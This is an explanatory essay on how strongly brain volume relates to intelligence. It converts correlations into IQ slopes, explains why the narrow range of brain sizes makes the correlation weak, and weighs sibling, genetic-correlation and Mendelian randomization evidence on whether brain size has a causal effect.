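The volume of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer of grey matter, is roughly its surface area multiplied by its thickness. Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues (2024), in *Brain maps of general cognitive function and spatial correlations*, measured all three in 38,379 people from UK Biobank, Generation Scotland and the Lothian Birth Cohort 1936. They estimated general cognitive function (*g*) from 5 to 13 tests, depending on the cohort. The standardized coefficients for the association with *g* were 0.178 for volume, 0.154 for surface area and 0.073 for average thickness.

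Larger area thus accounts for most of the association with cortical volume. The association with thickness was only just statistically significant. In a separate analysis of 39,519 people from the same cohorts, Moodie, Harris and colleagues (*General and specific patterns of cortical gene expression*, 2024) found similar associations for volume (0.180) and area (0.160), but the one for thickness (0.065) was not significant. The average also hides regional differences, since people with higher *g* had thicker tissue in some parts of the cortex and thinner tissue in others.

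The estimate for cortical volume is imprecise for such a large sample, with an interval from about 0.11 to 0.25. Moodie and colleagues combined the three cohorts in a way that allows the true association to differ between them, so disagreement among the cohorts widens the interval no matter how many people each one contains. UK Biobank also supplied 96 percent of the participants, so the study's agreement with earlier ones is only partly independent confirmation.

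Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, used scans of 38,824 people from the same three cohorts to trace the white matter fibres that connect 85 brain regions. People with more traced connections tended to have higher *g*, with coefficients of about 0.2 for measures of the whole network. But the number of connections correlated with total brain volume at 0.80. When the researchers adjusted for the size of each region, the average coefficient across regions fell from 0.10 to 0.03, so the count of connections seems to be largely another measure of brain size.

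In the same study, excluding people with conditions such as dementia or stroke reduced the associations between brain wiring and *g* by 1 to 7 percent in UK Biobank and by 2 to 28 percent in the Lothian cohort. If associations with brain volume behave similarly, these exclusions lower the UK Biobank estimates only slightly.

### Why the estimates differ

| Cohort and study | Age | Brain measure | Test | Held constant | Estimate |
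|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, Nave and colleagues | Over 40 | Tissue and fluid | Two-minute reasoning test | Sex, age, height, ancestry | 0.19 |
| UK Biobank, Nave and colleagues | Over 40 | Tissue and fluid | None (years of education) | Sex, age, height, ancestry | 0.12 |
| UK Biobank, Cox and colleagues | 44 to 81 | Tissue | Latent *g* from four tests | Sex, age, head position in scanner | 0.28 |
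| Three British cohorts, Moodie and colleagues | 26 to 84 | Cortex only | *g* scores from 5 to 13 tests | Sex, age, head position, site | 0.18 |
| CARDIA, Ament and colleagues | About 55 | Tissue as a share of skull volume | Average of three tests | Sex, age, race, site, education | 0.12 |

The two UK Biobank estimates for intelligence, 0.19 and 0.28, nearly agree when compared on the same basis. Cox and colleagues, who found 0.28, removed sex differences from both brain volume and test scores, so their estimate is better compared with the other study's coefficient within each sex, about 0.155. Dividing this by 0.59, the correlation between the two-minute test and *g*, gives 0.26. The controls for height and ancestry could explain the remaining gap.

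The estimate for the cortex is lower partly because the cortex is only part of the brain and partly because of the method. Moodie and colleagues first calculated a *g* score for each person and then related the scores to cortical volume. Such scores contain some error, which lowers the coefficient. A latent variable model mostly avoids this problem.

The best of these estimates for the correlation between *g* and whole-brain size is 0.28. It may be slightly low, because well-off volunteers probably vary less in ability than the population does, or slightly high, because some of the variation in older brains comes from shrinkage. The meta-analyses support a similar figure, slightly above 0.30.

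## Why a correlation is not a rate of return

A weak correlation does not imply a shallow slope, because the correlation also depends on how much people's brains differ in volume. The exact relationship is

*r* = *b* × SD(volume) / SD(IQ).

Here *r* is the correlation, *b* is the slope in IQ points per unit of volume, and SD(volume) and SD(IQ) are the standard deviations of brain volume and IQ in the population. The formula holds for any straight line of best fit, whether or not size causes the differences in score. For the five invented people in the first section, the slope was 0.01 points per cubic centimetre and the standard deviations were 141 cubic centimetres and 7.07 points. The formula gives 0.01 × 141 / 7.07, or 0.2, as before.

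According to *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (2022), the important difference between similar brains is proportional rather than absolute, so it helps to express volume as a percentage of the average. The standard deviation of volume then becomes the coefficient of variation, and the slope becomes the number of IQ points per 1 percent of volume.

### One slope, many correlations

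Suppose that every extra 1 percent of brain volume adds 0.4 IQ points, and that the standard deviation of brain volume is 9 percent of the mean. Differences in brain volume would by themselves give IQ scores a standard deviation of 9 × 0.4, or 3.6 points. If the actual standard deviation is the usual 15, everything else that affects scores must have a standard deviation of 14.56 points, because the variances of unrelated causes add up (3.6² + 14.56² = 15²). The correlation is 3.6/15, or 0.24, which is what Pietschnig and colleagues found for healthy people.

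If brain size varied twice as much and everything else stayed the same, size would contribute 7.2 points, the standard deviation of scores would rise to 16.2, and the correlation would rise to 0.44. The table includes two more invented populations with the same slope and other causes.

| Coefficient of variation of brain volume | Spread in scores due to size (SD, points) | Total spread in scores (SD, points) | Correlation | Variance explained |
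|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.2 | 14.6 | 0.08 | 0.7% |
| 9% | 3.6 | 15.0 | 0.24 | 6% |
| 18% | 7.2 | 16.2 | 0.44 | 20% |
| 40% | 16.0 | 21.6 | 0.74 | 55% |

An extra 1 percent of brain volume adds the same 0.4 points in every row, though the correlations alone might suggest that it adds nine times as many points in the last population as in the first. Different slopes can also produce the same correlation. If brains varied by only 4.5 percent, a slope of 0.8 points per 1 percent would give the familiar correlation of 0.24.

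These results match the correction for range restriction, with *u* now the ratio between two spreads of brain volume. Putting *r* = 0.24 and *u* = 2 into that formula gives 0.44. But researchers who correct for a narrow spread of IQs know the spread in the population they want to describe. No human population has brains that vary by 18 percent, so 0.44 applies only to a hypothetical population.

### How little brains vary

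A coefficient of variation of 18 or 40 percent would be very unusual for a brain but not for other organs. In *The evolution of human intelligence and the coefficient of additive genetic variance*, Miller and Penke (2007) pooled 11 MRI studies of healthy adults and found that brain volume had a coefficient of variation of 8.06 percent in men and 8.50 percent in women. In the figures they gathered for other parts of the body, the coefficient was about 16 percent for lung capacity, 24 percent for kneecap volume, 32 percent for the volume of the heart's left ventricle and 35 percent for thyroid volume. They found no other organ whose volume varied as little as the brain's.

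If brains varied as much as thyroid glands, and the average were 1,200 cubic centimetres, about one adult in six would have a brain larger than 1,620 cubic centimetres. With a slope of 0.4 IQ points per 1 percent of brain volume, the correlation would then be about 0.69. The comparison is a little unfair, since organs such as the heart and lungs can grow or shrink with use, as Miller and Penke note, while the skull limits the brain. But it shows how much the narrow range of brain sizes lowers the correlation. With the same slope, the correlation would reach 0.5 if brains varied by about 21 percent, more than twice as much as they do.

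Differences in brain volume also look smaller than they are, because volume grows with the cube of length. A brain with 8 percent more volume than average is only about 2.6 percent longer, wider and taller.

Brain volume has a similarly narrow range in other species. *Digitized endocasts and brains* (2025) reports a coefficient of variation of 10.6 percent for the volumes of endocasts (casts of the space inside the skull) from eight fossils of *Bathygenys*, an extinct hoofed mammal. It also cites an earlier analysis in which about 10 percent was a good fit for house cats, chimpanzees, and living and fossil members of the human lineage. A narrow range is therefore normal within a species and needs no explanation specific to human intelligence.

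Miller and Penke think that natural selection has kept human brain size close to the average, perhaps through the dangers of childbirth, which Yudkowsky also mentions. They cite a study in Zaire in which 6.9 percent of first-time mothers needed an emergency caesarean because the baby's head did not fit through the pelvis. If childbirth explains the narrow range of brain sizes, we can't infer from that range how much a larger brain would improve thinking.

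### Turning correlations into slopes

Rearranging the formula gives the slope:

*b* = *r* × SD(IQ) / SD(volume).

With a standard deviation of 15 points for IQ and 9 percent for brain volume, a correlation of 0.24 corresponds to a slope of 0.24 × 15 / 9, or 0.40 IQ points per 1 percent difference in volume. The next table gives the slopes for four published estimates and extrapolates each one to a brain of twice the average volume. This is far beyond the range of the data, and nobody has observed the gains in the last two columns.

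| Correlation | Where it comes from | IQ points per 1% of volume | Points per doubling, if scores rise with the logarithm of volume | Points per doubling, if scores rise in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | Nave and colleagues | 0.32 | 22 | 32 |
| 0.24 | Pietschnig and colleagues | 0.40 | 28 | 40 |
| 0.33 | McDaniel | 0.55 | 38 | 55 |
| 0.40 | Gignac and Bates | 0.67 | 46 | 67 |

On a straight line, a brain that starts at 1,200 cubic centimetres gains the same number of points from each extra 12 cubic centimetres, which is 1 percent of its starting volume. Doubling its volume therefore adds 100 times as many points as a 1 percent increase. On a logarithmic curve, each increase of 1 percent of the brain's current volume adds the same number of points, so a larger brain needs more tissue to gain another point. Doubling then adds about 69 times as many points as a 1 percent increase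 (100 times the natural logarithm of 2), and a second doubling adds the same amount again.

The totals are large because doubling brain volume means an increase of about 11 standard deviations. The same slopes predict modest differences in score across the ordinary range of brain volumes. A person whose brain is 9 percent larger than average would be expected to score 3 to 6 points higher.

The assumed 9 percent is close to what researchers have measured. In *Sex Differences in the Adult Human Brain*, Ritchie, Cox and colleagues (2018) report brain volumes for 5,216 UK Biobank members. Women averaged 1,116 cubic centimetres with a standard deviation of 90, and men averaged 1,234 with a standard deviation of 98. The standard deviation is therefore about 8 percent of the mean within each sex. For men, this is slightly more than the 7 percent implied by the combined figures in the previous section.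 For both sexes together it is about 9.5 percent, as Cox and colleagues also found. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* cites two older collections of brain weights, in which the standard deviation was 10 percent of the mean in 906 people and 9 percent in 1,656.

With a correlation of 0.24, the slope is 0.45 points per 1 percent if the spread is 8 percent, and 0.36 if it is 10 percent. The choice of spread matters less than the choice of correlation, but both should come from the same comparison. Cox and colleagues held sex constant when they found a correlation of 0.28 with *g*, so their result should be paired with the 8 percent spread within each sex, which gives a slope of about 0.52 points per 1 percent.

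The slopes already reported for two cohorts allow a more direct check of the 0.32 in the first row of the table. In UK Biobank, Nave and colleagues found a slope of 0.17 standard deviations, or about 2.6 IQ points, per 100 cubic centimetres of tissue volume. That volume is about 8.6 percent of the average brain in the cohort, so the slope is 0.30 points per 1 percent. Goriely's slope for the Dunedin study is 2.5 points per 100 cubic centimetres. The line reaches an IQ of 100 at 1,152 cubic centimetres, and a 1 percent difference from that volume corresponds to 0.29 points. Both results are close to 0.32.

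For *g*, where the best estimate of the correlation is slightly above 0.30, the slope is probably about 0.5 points per 1 percent.

### Where the argument for weak returns fails

The argument from a weak correlation to weak returns usually goes unstated. Written out, it might look like this:

1. Brain volume and intelligence correlate at about 0.24.
2. Brain volume therefore accounts for about 6 percent of the variance in test scores.
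3. A given increase in brain volume therefore goes with only a small increase in score.
4. Much larger brains would therefore be only slightly more intelligent.

The correlation is well established, and squaring it gives about 6 percent, the share of the variance in intelligence associated with brain volume. Calculating the effect of a given increase in volume from that share also requires knowing how much brains vary. In the invented populations, the share ranged from 0.7 to 55 percent while the effect of an extra 1 percent of volume stayed the same. Given how much human brains vary, the effect is 0.4 IQ points per 1 percent of volume, which may be small or large depending on the size of the increase being considered.

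Even with this mistake corrected, the conclusion about much larger brains would still require evidence either that size itself contributes little to the difference in scores or that the curve flattens soon after the human range ends. Both may be true, but a correlation of 0.24 is not evidence for either.

Pietschnig and colleagues conclude from the modest correlation that the mere number of neurons, or of the glial cells that support them, is unlikely to explain why some people are more intelligent than others. This is reasonable as a claim about most of the difference between people, but it doesn't imply that additional neurons would do little to raise intelligence.

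The same paper converts the variance explained into IQ points in a way that makes brain size look unimportant. It attributes 0.9 points of a 10-point IQ gap between two people to brain size if brain size explains 6 percent of the variance, and 2.4 points if it explains 16 percent. These figures appear to be 6 and 16 percent of the 15-point standard deviation, but the expected contributions to a 10-point gap are 0.6 and 1.6 points.

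Even the corrected figures only estimate how much brain volume contributes to a given gap in IQ. Estimating returns requires starting from a gap in volume and finding the expected gap in IQ. Most gaps in IQ have other causes, so the contribution of volume to them is small. With a correlation of 0.24, people whose IQs are 10 points apart differ in brain volume by only about 1.4 percent on average, which accounts for about 0.6 points of the gap. With the same correlation, two people whose brains differ in volume by 9 percent will differ in IQ by 3.6 points on average, six times as much.

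### A narrow range is not evidence of large returns

Human brains vary little in size, so a weak correlation between brain volume and intelligence is compatible with large returns, and doubling the brain might add 30 or 40 IQ points. This shows only that large returns are possible. People who reject the argument for weak returns sometimes go too far and conclude that returns are large.

Although brain volume varies over a narrow range, the measured correlation also rules out a very steep slope near the average brain size. With standard deviations of 9 percent for volume and 15 points for IQ, a slope of one IQ point per 1 percent of volume would give a correlation of 9/15, or 0.6, and the large studies would have found it. Even a perfect correlation would allow only 1.67 points per 1 percent.

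The evidence does not determine the shape of the curve further out. The four curves below all have a slope of 0.4 points per 1 percent at the average volume. The first two columns of results cover the range within two standard deviations of the average, which includes about 95 percent of people.

| Shape of the curve | Brain 18% smaller | Brain 18% larger | Brain doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to 25% above average, then flat | −7.2 | +7.2 | +10 |
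| Logarithmic | −7.9 | +6.6 | +28 |
| Straight throughout | −7.2 | +7.2 | +40 |
| Bending slightly upward | −6.6 | +7.8 | +60 |

(The last curve adds 0.4*x* + 0.002*x*² points for a brain that is *x* percent above average.)

Within the range that includes most people, the curves differ by less than 1.5 points, while individual scores scatter around any of them with a standard deviation of more than 14 points. After a doubling of brain volume, the highest and lowest curves are 50 points apart.

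A very large study could detect some of these differences. With a good IQ test, researchers would need more than 30,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of telling the logarithmic curve from the straight line. A cohort like UK Biobank could supply that many, although its short tests would raise the number needed.

The curve that goes flat is much harder to detect. If brain volume follows a bell curve with a coefficient of variation of 9 percent, only about 37 of the 13,608 people in the study by Nave and colleagues would have brains more than 25 percent larger than average. That curve predicts that those 37 would score, on average, about 1 point lower than the straight line predicts, but chance alone would typically move their average by more than 2 points. Even 100,000 scans would probably be too few to distinguish the curve from the line, and they would still include nobody with a brain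 twice the average size.

Goriely's line for the Dunedin study predicts an IQ of 71 for a brain with no volume. The line still summarizes the brains in that study well, but there is no more reason to trust it at 2,300 cubic centimetres than at zero.

### What the other 94 percent shows

If brain volume accounts for 6 percent of the variance, 94 percent comes from everything else. When brains vary in size as little as human brains do, other differences matter far more than size. In the example with a slope of 0.4, size spreads scores by 3.6 points and everything else spreads them by 14.56, about four times as much.

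Brain volume is therefore a poor guide even to which of two people has the higher IQ. Someone who always picks the person with the larger brain will be right about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

Some of the 94 percent is measurement error in the test, which makes up a tenth of the total variance if the test's reliability is 0.9. The rest includes other differences in people's brains and lives.

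Comparing the sexes suggests that these other differences can offset a difference in size. In the UK Biobank sample that Ritchie and colleagues studied, men's brains were 10.6 percent larger on average, so a slope of 0.4 would predict a gap of about 4 IQ points. Since the sexes hardly differ in mean intelligence, Deary and colleagues think that several features of the brain's structure, function and connections probably compensate. Ritchie and colleagues did find that men scored 0.18 standard deviations, or 2.7 points, higher on UK Biobank's short reasoning test. But that gap is still smaller than the slope predicts, and one brief test in a group of volunteers is weak evidence about the population.

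The 94 percent of variance in intelligence left unexplained by brain volume doesn't measure how much a larger brain could add to intelligence. If everyone's brain had the same volume, volume would explain none of the variance, whether doubling the brain added 5 points or 50.

### What an IQ point measures

Another weakness of slopes in IQ points is that an IQ point is not a fixed amount of ability. Miller and Penke contrast IQ with brain volume. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres is three times the size of a chimpanzee brain of 400. But a person with an IQ of 150 is not twice as bright as someone with an IQ of 75, because the IQ scale has no true zero and test makers chose its mean and standard deviation by convention.

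If IQ were rescaled to a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same people's scores would vary by 20 percent of the mean instead of 15 percent. Comparing a 9 percent variation in brain volume with a 15 percent variation in IQ is therefore meaningless.

A gain of 28 IQ points would take an average person above about 97 percent of the population, and a gain of 40 points would take them above 99.6 percent. How much more this person could learn, invent or produce depends on the size of the differences in ability between people, which the IQ scale doesn't measure. If a test maker ranked a hundred typists and converted the ranks to scores with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the fastest typist would get the same score whether she typed one word a minute more than the slowest or a hundred more.

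A slope in IQ points also depends on the population test makers use to set the scale. In the invented population whose brains vary by 40 percent, scores had a standard deviation of 21.6 points on our scale. Test makers there would rescale the scores to a standard deviation of 15, so each of their points would represent a larger difference in performance. They would report a slope of 0.28 points per 1 percent of volume where we would report 0.4, even though the relationship between brain volume and performance would be the same.

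The IQ scale becomes less meaningful the further a calculation goes beyond the people who took the tests. With a correlation of 0.24, extending the straight line to a brain of four times the average volume gives an IQ of 220. This is eight standard deviations above the mean, a level that fewer than one person in a quadrillion would reach on a bell curve. There are no people to compare such a score with, so it has no clear meaning.

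Whether returns diminish depends partly on the scale used to measure them. On the logarithmic curve, each extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain volume adds fewer IQ points than the last. But if a point near the top of the IQ scale represents a larger difference in what people can do than a point near the middle, returns could be constant or even increasing when measured in accomplishments.

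## Whether brain size is a cause of the difference

The slope of about 0.5 IQ points per 1 percent of brain volume measures the return to size only if the extra volume causes the extra points. If larger brains and higher scores merely have a common cause, the true return is zero.

### Other explanations

Childhood nutrition and illness could explain part of the correlation by affecting both brain size and intelligence. *Morphometric traits predict educational attainment independently of socioeconomic background* notes that skull size depends partly on the resources available during growth. Family background could also contribute, because parents with more money and education can often provide both better food and more help with schoolwork.

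Mating patterns could also produce a correlation. Lee and Morris (2025), in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, describe how people with higher IQs tend to prefer taller partners. Their children inherit genes for height from one parent and genes for higher IQ from the other. After some generations, the two sets of genes become correlated in the population, even if neither trait affects the other. Brain size and intelligence would become correlated in the same way if people with larger brains tended to mate with people with higher IQs.

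Some genes may affect brain size and intelligence separately, which geneticists call pleiotropy. For example, a gene that regulates cell growth might enlarge the brain and also raise intelligence by improving the signals between nerve cells, in which case the extra volume would not cause the higher intelligence.

Finally, intelligence might affect brain size. More intelligent people may look after their health better and lose less brain tissue as they age. This can't explain much of the correlation between intelligence and intracranial volume, because intracranial volume hardly changes in adulthood.

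Nave and colleagues' coefficient hardly changed when they added controls, which counts against some of these explanations. But neighbourhood deprivation in middle age is a crude guide to what a person ate as a small child, and they couldn't control for causes they hadn't measured.

### Comparing siblings

Siblings who grow up together share parents, a home, a neighbourhood and much of their diet. If these shared factors explain the correlation, the sibling with the larger brain should have no advantage in intelligence. The table shows six invented people from three families.

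| Family | Sibling with the smaller brain | Sibling with the larger brain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,100 cubic cm, IQ 93 | 1,140 cubic cm, IQ 91 |
| B | 1,180 cubic cm, IQ 99 | 1,220 cubic cm, IQ 101 |
| C | 1,260 cubic cm, IQ 108 | 1,300 cubic cm, IQ 108 |

Across all six people, the correlation between brain volume and IQ is 0.95. But the larger-brained sibling scores 2 points lower in family A, 2 points higher in family B and the same in family C, so the average advantage is zero. The within-family correlation, which relates siblings' differences in brain size to their differences in score, is also zero, so the whole association comes from something that differs between families.

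Comparing siblings also removes the effect of mating patterns. A parent has two copies of each gene and passes on one at random. Suppose a father carries one copy of a variant that enlarges the brain and, far away in the genome, one copy of a variant that raises test scores. A child who inherits the first variant is no more likely to inherit the second than a sibling who didn't inherit the first, so mating patterns can't make the larger-brained sibling score higher.

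Comparing siblings does not rule out all other explanations. One sibling may have had a serious illness or a difficult birth that affected both brain growth and learning. A gene that affects brain size and intelligence separately will also produce a correlation within families, and so will reverse causation, in which intelligence affects brain size.

### Why the early results conflicted

An older study of 28,992 children aged 4 and 7 used head circumference in place of brain volume. The within-family correlation with IQ was 57 percent as large as the between-family correlation, which relates the average head size of each family's children to their average IQ. For pairs of siblings who correlate at about 0.5 in both traits, the ordinary correlation is a weighted average of the two, with three quarters of the weight on the between-family figure, so the within-family correlation would be about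 64 percent of the ordinary one.

That suggests a real effect, but children mature at different speeds. A seven-year-old who is ahead of a sibling in physical growth may also be ahead in mental development, and both advantages may disappear by adulthood.

Studying adults avoids this problem. In *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families* (2000), Schoenemann, Budinger and colleagues scanned and tested 36 pairs of sisters and found no clear tendency for the sister with the larger brain to score higher. Another study of about the same size found no such tendency either.

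These studies were too small to settle the question. With 36 pairs, a correlation must reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant. If the true within-family correlation is 0.18, as later research suggests, a study of this size has only about an 18 percent chance of detecting it, and two such studies would both miss it about two times in three. Researchers would need roughly 240 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

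The sample size was more reasonable in 2000, when the MRI studies available to Schoenemann and colleagues showed an average correlation of about 0.4. A sample of 36 pairs would have given them about a two-thirds chance of detecting a correlation that large. Their result is therefore some evidence against a within-family correlation of 0.4, but weak evidence against one of 0.2.

Errors in test scores also tend to make within-family correlations understate the true ones, especially in twins, unless the correlations are corrected. Subtracting one sibling's score from the other's removes much of what they have in common but keeps the errors in both scores. If a test has a reliability of 0.9 and siblings' scores correlate at 0.45, the reliability of the difference is (0.9 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45), or 0.82. For identical twins whose scores correlate at 0.8, it is only 0.5.

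### Larger sibling samples

Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, used two much larger samples. The first was 1,022 adults from the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-scanning study that includes many siblings. After correction for measurement error, the within-family correlation between brain volume and intelligence was 0.18. The second was 2,698 people from a twin study in Minnesota, with head circumferences instead of brain scans. The corrected correlation in that sample was 0.19.

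Both results had p-values below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either. The size of the effect remains uncertain. For a correlation of 0.18, a p-value below 0.001 implies a standard error of at most about 0.055, so the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.07 or as high as 0.29.

The Minnesota sample included 865 pairs of identical twins and 484 pairs of fraternal twins. Identical twins have essentially the same genes, so if genes affect brain size and intelligence separately, they can produce a correlation within fraternal pairs but not within identical ones. An effect of brain size itself should appear in both. A single figure for all the twins can't separate these possibilities, though the large share of identical pairs makes it harder to attribute the whole correlation to genes.

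The best population figure to compare with the within-family correlation of 0.18 is the 0.28 that Cox and colleagues found, because their method also allowed for errors in the tests. The within-family correlation is 64 percent of that, the same share as in the rough calculation for the older study of children. The agreement is partly luck, because the newer estimate is imprecise.

The correlation could be lower among siblings even if the slope were unchanged, because siblings vary less than strangers do. This depends on whether siblings are more alike in one trait than in the other. According to *What Twin Studies Tell Us About the Heritability of Brain Development*, genetic differences accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in total brain volume in a Dutch sample of 258 twins and siblings. Siblings share about half of the genetic variation, so their brain volumes should correlate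 at about 0.45. Their IQs usually correlate at about the same level. The spread of each trait therefore shrinks by a similar proportion within families, and the slope falls roughly in line with the correlation, to about two thirds of its value in the population.

### Genes that affect both traits

Geneticists use genome-wide association studies to look for genes that affect a trait. They compare many people at millions of places in the genome where people's DNA differs, testing one place at a time whether those with one version of the DNA, called a variant, have more of the trait than those with another. The typical variant has a tiny effect, and with millions of tests some will seem to matter by chance, so researchers usually count a result as significant only if its p-value is below 0.00000005.

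The genetic correlation between two traits measures how far the variants that raise one also raise the other, across the whole genome. Researchers can estimate it from separate studies of brain size and intelligence, without scanning and testing the same people.

Jansen and colleagues estimate the genetic correlation between brain volume and intelligence at 0.24, and at 0.21 in a separate analysis in the same paper. *Morphometric traits predict educational attainment independently of socioeconomic background* cites two other estimates, 0.25 and 0.27, and *Intelligence, educational attainment, and brain structure in those at familial high‐risk* cites an earlier one of 0.29. The true figure is probably about 0.25, close to the ordinary correlation between brain volume and test scores.

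A genetic correlation between brain size and intelligence does not establish that size is a cause, because mating patterns and pleiotropy can both produce such a correlation. Family background can too, since parents who carry variants that helped them stay in school pass on those variants and also give their children a better diet.

The figures for education suggest that such things contribute. Intelligence and years of education have a genetic correlation of about 0.7. If brain size affected education only by raising intelligence, its genetic correlation with education should be about 0.7 times its genetic correlation with intelligence, or 0.15 if the latter is 0.21. Jansen and colleagues found 0.22. *Morphometric traits predict educational attainment independently of socioeconomic background* cites a UK Biobank analysis that found a genetic correlation of 0.53 between intracranial volume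 and household income, which is too high for intelligence alone to explain. These estimates are noisy, but they suggest that some of the genetic association of brain size with education and income has little to do with any effect of brain size on thinking ability.

### An uneven overlap

The pattern of shared genetic variants may help show the direction of the effect. If brain size affects intelligence, any variant that enlarges the brain should raise intelligence a little. But a variant that raises intelligence need not enlarge the brain, since it could work by improving the connections between nerve cells.

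Jansen and colleagues found what looks like this pattern. In their study of brain size in 47,316 people, all 24 leading variants shifted intelligence in the same direction as brain volume. If the directions were random, all 24 would agree, or all 24 would disagree, about once in 8 million tries. But of the 243 leading variants from a study of intelligence, only 151 (62 percent) shifted brain volume in the same direction, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. If some of these 243 variants always agreed and the rest agreed half the time, the first group would make up about a quarter of the total.

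Lee and Morris regard this asymmetry as evidence that brain size affects intelligence. The comparison is uneven, though, because the intelligence study had 269,867 people, nearly six times as many as the brain-size study. A small effect is therefore much easier to detect in the intelligence data.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each trait affects the other equally, so that a variant that raises one by one unit raises the other by 0.14 units. A typical leading variant has an effect about six times its standard error in the study that discovered it. A brain-size variant's effect on intelligence would then be about two standard errors in the larger study, and its apparent direction would be right about 98 percent of the time. An intelligence variant's effect on brain size would be only about a third of a standard error in the smaller study, and its apparent direction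 would be right about 64 percent of the time. These figures are close to the observed 100 and 62 percent. The counts are therefore good evidence that the two traits share genetic causes, but weak evidence about which trait affects the other.

Lee and colleagues used a more careful method that includes variants throughout the genome, even those with effects too weak to be statistically significant. It produces a "genetic causality proportion", which is 0 if the genetic overlap between two traits is symmetrical and 1 if every genetic influence that raises the first trait also raises the second. For intracranial volume and years of education, it was 0.72. This supports an effect of brain size, but the estimate relies on a study of head size in only about 10,000 people, and it is for education rather than intelligence.

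According to Lee and Morris, the near-perfect agreement among brain-size variants weakens when larger studies add more variants. Chance is part of the reason, because larger studies can detect variants with smaller effects, and the direction of a smaller effect on intelligence is harder to estimate correctly. By the same calculation, about four of the 64 brain-size variants from a study of about 79,000 people would appear to affect intelligence in the wrong direction, even if brain size always affected intelligence.

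Biology may also be part of the reason. In *Thirty novel sequence variants impacting human intracranial volume*, Nawaz, Einarsson and colleagues (2022) found 64 variants associated with intracranial volume, some of which seem to act on the skull. Rare mutations in the gene *GLI3* make the skull bones fuse too early, and Nawaz and colleagues speculate that a common variant of the gene, which is associated with a larger intracranial volume, delays the fusing. Another variant affects *FRZB*, a gene involved in bone formation. A variant that makes room in the skull without adding useful brain tissue would not be expected to raise intelligence.

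### Mendelian randomization

Mendelian randomization uses genetic variants to estimate how much one trait affects another. Because parents pass on variants at random, people who inherit more of the variants for large brains are a little like the treatment group in a medical trial. If those variants affect intelligence test scores only through brain size, dividing the difference in scores by the difference in brain size gives the effect of size on scores.

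Qian, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length*, used ten genetic variants that affect the size of babies' heads. One of them, near the gene *SBNO1*, is associated with a head 0.091 standard deviations larger and a test score 0.016 standard deviations higher. If the whole difference in score comes from head size, an increase of one standard deviation in head size raises scores by 0.016/0.091, or 0.18 standard deviations. The same calculation gives 0.13 for the variant near *HMGA2*, 0.27 for *DDX27* and 0.03 for *ZNF423*. The average of all ten, with more weight on the more precise estimates, was 0.14, or about 2 IQ points for each standard deviation of head circumference.

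Qian and colleagues found no clear effect of birth weight or birth length, which is some evidence against the idea that variants for general growth produce both large heads and high scores. But because the study of head size had only 10,768 infants, just two of the ten variants met the usual standard of significance, and the other eight met a much looser one.

The table compares this estimate with two others. Each number is the change in one trait, in standard deviations, for a change of one standard deviation in the other.

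| Study | Measure of size | Effect of size on test scores | Effect of test scores on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Brain volume, pooled with skull and head measurements | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Qian and colleagues | Infant head circumference | 0.14 | Not estimated |
| Nawaz and colleagues | Intracranial volume | 0.14 for a reasoning test, 0.10 for *g* | 0.19 |

Taken at face value, the estimates of the causal effect of brain size are large. Nawaz and colleagues' estimate of 0.14 is for UK Biobank's two-minute reasoning test. Nave and colleagues found ordinary regression coefficients of 0.15 and 0.16 for the two sexes on the same test, so nearly all of the slope would be causal. The estimate for *g* is much less favourable to a causal explanation. It is smaller than the estimate for the short test, but it should be larger, because brain volume correlates more strongly with *g*.

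*Deciphering the influence of socioeconomic status on brain structure* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used two separate groups of UK Biobank members. It identified genetic variants associated with brain size, holding height constant, in about 38,000 members with brain scans. It estimated the variants' effects on reasoning scores in 183,321 members who had not been scanned and had no close relatives in the first group. Larger total brain volume again went with higher cognitive ability (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁵).

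The coefficient was 0.00000397 in the "original unit of measure". The paper doesn't specify the unit of volume, so the coefficient can't be safely converted to IQ points per 100 cubic centimetres.

The estimate also showed marked heterogeneity, meaning that different variants gave very different estimates of the effect of brain size. If the variants affected test scores only through brain size, and size had the same effect on scores whatever caused it, these estimates should differ only by chance. Xia and colleagues found that the probability of so much variation arising by chance alone was about 2 in 10 billion. At least some variants must therefore affect test scores by other routes, or affect brain size in ways that matter more for intelligence than others.

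### How the method can fail

Mendelian randomization gives the right answer only under three assumptions:

1. The variants really do affect brain size.
2. Nothing else that affects test scores, such as family background, is more common among people who carry the variants.
3. The variants affect test scores only through brain size.

The first assumption is fairly safe in the larger studies, since their variants pass a strict test of significance. The second is less secure. A child inherits variants at random from its parents, but these studies compare people from different families. People with many variants for large brains tend to have parents who also carry many of them, and those parents may have raised their children differently from other parents. Mating patterns can also link variants for brain size with variants for intelligence.

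Family data give some idea of how large this bias might be. Lee and Morris describe research on a polygenic score, which adds up the effects of many variants to predict a trait. When the researchers held the parents' scores constant, so that only the random part of inheritance remained, the score's effect on IQ was about 80 percent as large as before. If the bias for brain-size variants is similar, it accounts for about a fifth of the apparent effect of brain size.

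The third assumption worries researchers most. Nawaz and colleagues found that 54 of their 64 variants coincided with variants already linked to other traits, including height, heart disease and personality. One example is a long stretch of chromosome 17 that some people carry in reverse order. The reversed version is associated with a smaller intracranial volume, lower cognitive scores and more neuroticism. The stretch contains several genes, so one may affect the skull while another affects how the brain works.

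A method called MR-Egger can detect some failures of this kind. It tests whether variants with almost no effect on brain size still go with higher test scores, as they should if variants tend to raise scores by other routes. Neither Xia and colleagues nor Nawaz and colleagues found any sign of this. This suggests that the other routes behind the heterogeneity roughly cancel out, which would make the estimate less precise but not too high.

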